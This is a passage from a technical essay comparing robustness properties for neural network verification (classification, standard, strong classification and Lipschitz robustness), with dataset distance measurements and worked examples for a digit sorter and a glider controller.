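CR and SCR assume that no true class boundary crosses the ball. Casadio and colleagues accept this assumption as usually valid because most datasets give each image a single label. But a single label is weak evidence for the assumption, since annotators have to choose one even when an image is ambiguous.

Distances between images of different classes are better evidence. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* measured them in L∞, leaving out a handful of duplicated or very noisy images:

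| Distance | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual ε | 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 0.005 |
| Closest training images of different classes | 0.737 | 0.212 | 0.094 | 0.180 |
| Closest test and training images of different classes | 0.812 | 0.220 | 0.110 | 0.224 |

If the closest images with different labels are more than 2ε apart, no ε-balls around differently labelled images overlap, so some classifier can satisfy classification robustness (CR) around every image. Every dataset meets this condition at its usual ε.

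Many experiments use larger radii. On MNIST the balls begin to overlap at ε = 0.369, half the distance of 0.737 between the closest two images with different classes. At ε = 0.4, the image halfway between them lies in both balls, and CR requires it to have two different classes. Flinkow, Pearlmutter and Monahan used this radius in 2024, but they trained for SR, with δ = 0.1 on probabilities. SR can still be satisfied at this radius, because the outputs at the two images can each differ from the output at the halfway point by 0.1, and so from each other by 0.2. The network could give a class 60% at one image and 40% at the other, but it couldn't classify both correctly with high confidence.

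The measurements show that the balls don't overlap, so the labels are consistent, but a ball may still contain images that a person would label differently from the one at its centre. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, each ball in the closest pair reaches four fifths of the way to the midpoint between their centres.

SR and LR assume that the correct output changes slowly as the input changes, and they assume nothing about classes. The slow-change assumption fails near a real class boundary if the network should be confident on both sides.

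All four properties also assume that the ball contains inputs worth protecting. Flinkow and colleagues observe that every point near an image is also an image, but the ball around a sentence's numerical encoding may contain no other valid sentence. For controllers, they prefer regions defined by physical quantities, with requirements that exclude only unsafe actions. For example, when another aircraft is close, a collision-avoidance network may choose any of four turns as long as it doesn't report that the way is clear, a requirement that none of the four robustness properties can express.

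### What δ, η and L mean to a user

Casadio and colleagues rate CR as the easiest property to interpret because its only parameter is ε. SR and SCR come next. On probabilities, δ = 0.05 means five percentage points and η = 0.9 means at least 90% confidence. On logits, δ relates to odds. If two logits each move by 1 in opposite directions, the odds between their classes change by a factor of e², about 7.4. A threshold η on a single logit is meaningless because a logit has no meaning on its own.

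They consider Lipschitz robustness (LR) the most desirable property but the hardest to interpret, since L limits how much the output can change relative to the change in the input. With L = 2, for example, the output probabilities for an image of a digit can change by at most twice the pixel distance, which has no obvious meaning. L also depends on arbitrary conventions such as the pixel scale. If pixels run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, L becomes 255 times smaller.

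For a classifier, L is meaningful when combined with the margin to give a certified radius. This radius, measured in pixel units, is the number a user needs. Hu and colleagues, for example, fix L at 1 and report only accuracy at a given radius.

Physical inputs can offer a natural scale for comparing changes, but only if the units are handled carefully. In the glider data, pitch runs from −0.93 to −0.07 and horizontal position from 0.48 to 41.7. A change of 0.1 is 12% of the first range and 0.24% of the second, so Kessler and colleagues rescale the inputs before attacking them. The value L = 0.3 in the experiment of Flinkow and colleagues is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale. If the output stays within its range, which is 0.012 wide, two inputs can violate LR only when they are less than 0.04 apart, yet 42% of random samples violated it. Either the region was very small or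 the constraint used rescaled quantities.

### Should one avoid classification robustness?

Casadio and colleagues advise against CR and SCR because both can be inconsistent near a class boundary. CR also permits the jump from 51% to 91%, which they disapprove of. CR is undesirable over the whole input space because the network would then assign every input to the same class, whereas SR and LR can hold everywhere without harm. Casadio and colleagues also recommend training for LR even when the aim is to prove SR.

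Most verification work still uses CR, as Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge, and Brau and colleagues describe the share of images that are both correctly classified and robust as the standard measure in the literature. One good reason is that users who act on the predicted class care whether it changes. CR also has no second threshold, so results from different networks are comparable at the same ε and norm, and shrinking the logits can't improve them. Verifiers can also encode CR as a few comparisons between outputs.

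The inconsistency is real, but the standard image datasets don't produce conflicting labels at their usual radii, so the advice to avoid CR is too strong there. The advice is sound for data with many borderline cases, such as medical images on which doctors disagree. Even then, one can shrink ε around the disputed images or leave them out of the requirement. SR and LR need a check on accuracy and margins, because a network can satisfy them with outputs that barely change across inputs.

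### A digit classifier

Suppose a post office sorts letters by the most probable digit. The digits resemble MNIST, and repeated scans of the same envelope differ by up to 0.08 per pixel. Only the predicted class affects the sorting, so CR is the right property. An L∞ radius of ε = 0.1 covers the scanner's variation and is far below 0.369, the radius at which labels begin to conflict. Adversarial training targets CR, which needs no threshold other than ε.

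Now suppose the machine sends any digit below 90% confidence to a person. A jump from 51% to 91% would bypass that check, so the post office should also require SR on probabilities, with δ = 0.1. Then, whenever the machine acts on a digit with at least 90% confidence, the original image must give that digit at least 80%, so it is the top digit there too.

TRADES suits this requirement because keeping its KL divergence to at most 0.02 guarantees δ = 0.1. If the verifier can't handle softmax, proving SR on the logits with δ = 0.2 is enough, though this is stricter than necessary for confident predictions. The post office should also record how many letters the machine sorts without help, because a constant or flattened network would send every letter to a person.

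### A glider controller

The glider's output is a command that small sensor errors constantly affect. LR suits it better than SR because LR keeps the movements caused by small errors proportionally small, while SR allows even the tiniest error to cause the largest permitted movement.

Suppose position is accurate to 0.5 and pitch to 0.02. We first divide each input by its own sensor error, so that an L∞ distance of 1 means every sensor is off by at most its normal error. Setting ε = 4 allows for occasional errors four times as large. If the mechanism tolerates movements of 0.0006, or 5% of the output range, then L = 0.0006.

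The data may rule this out. Suppose two recorded states are 4 apart and need commands that differ by 0.006. LR allows a difference of only 0.0024, so the controller must be wrong by at least 0.0018, or 15% of the output range, in one of them. Raising L to 0.0015 would remove the conflict, but a normal sensor error could then move the output by 12.5% of its range. With sensors twice as accurate, the same states would be 8 apart on the new scale, and L = 0.00075 would allow the required difference.
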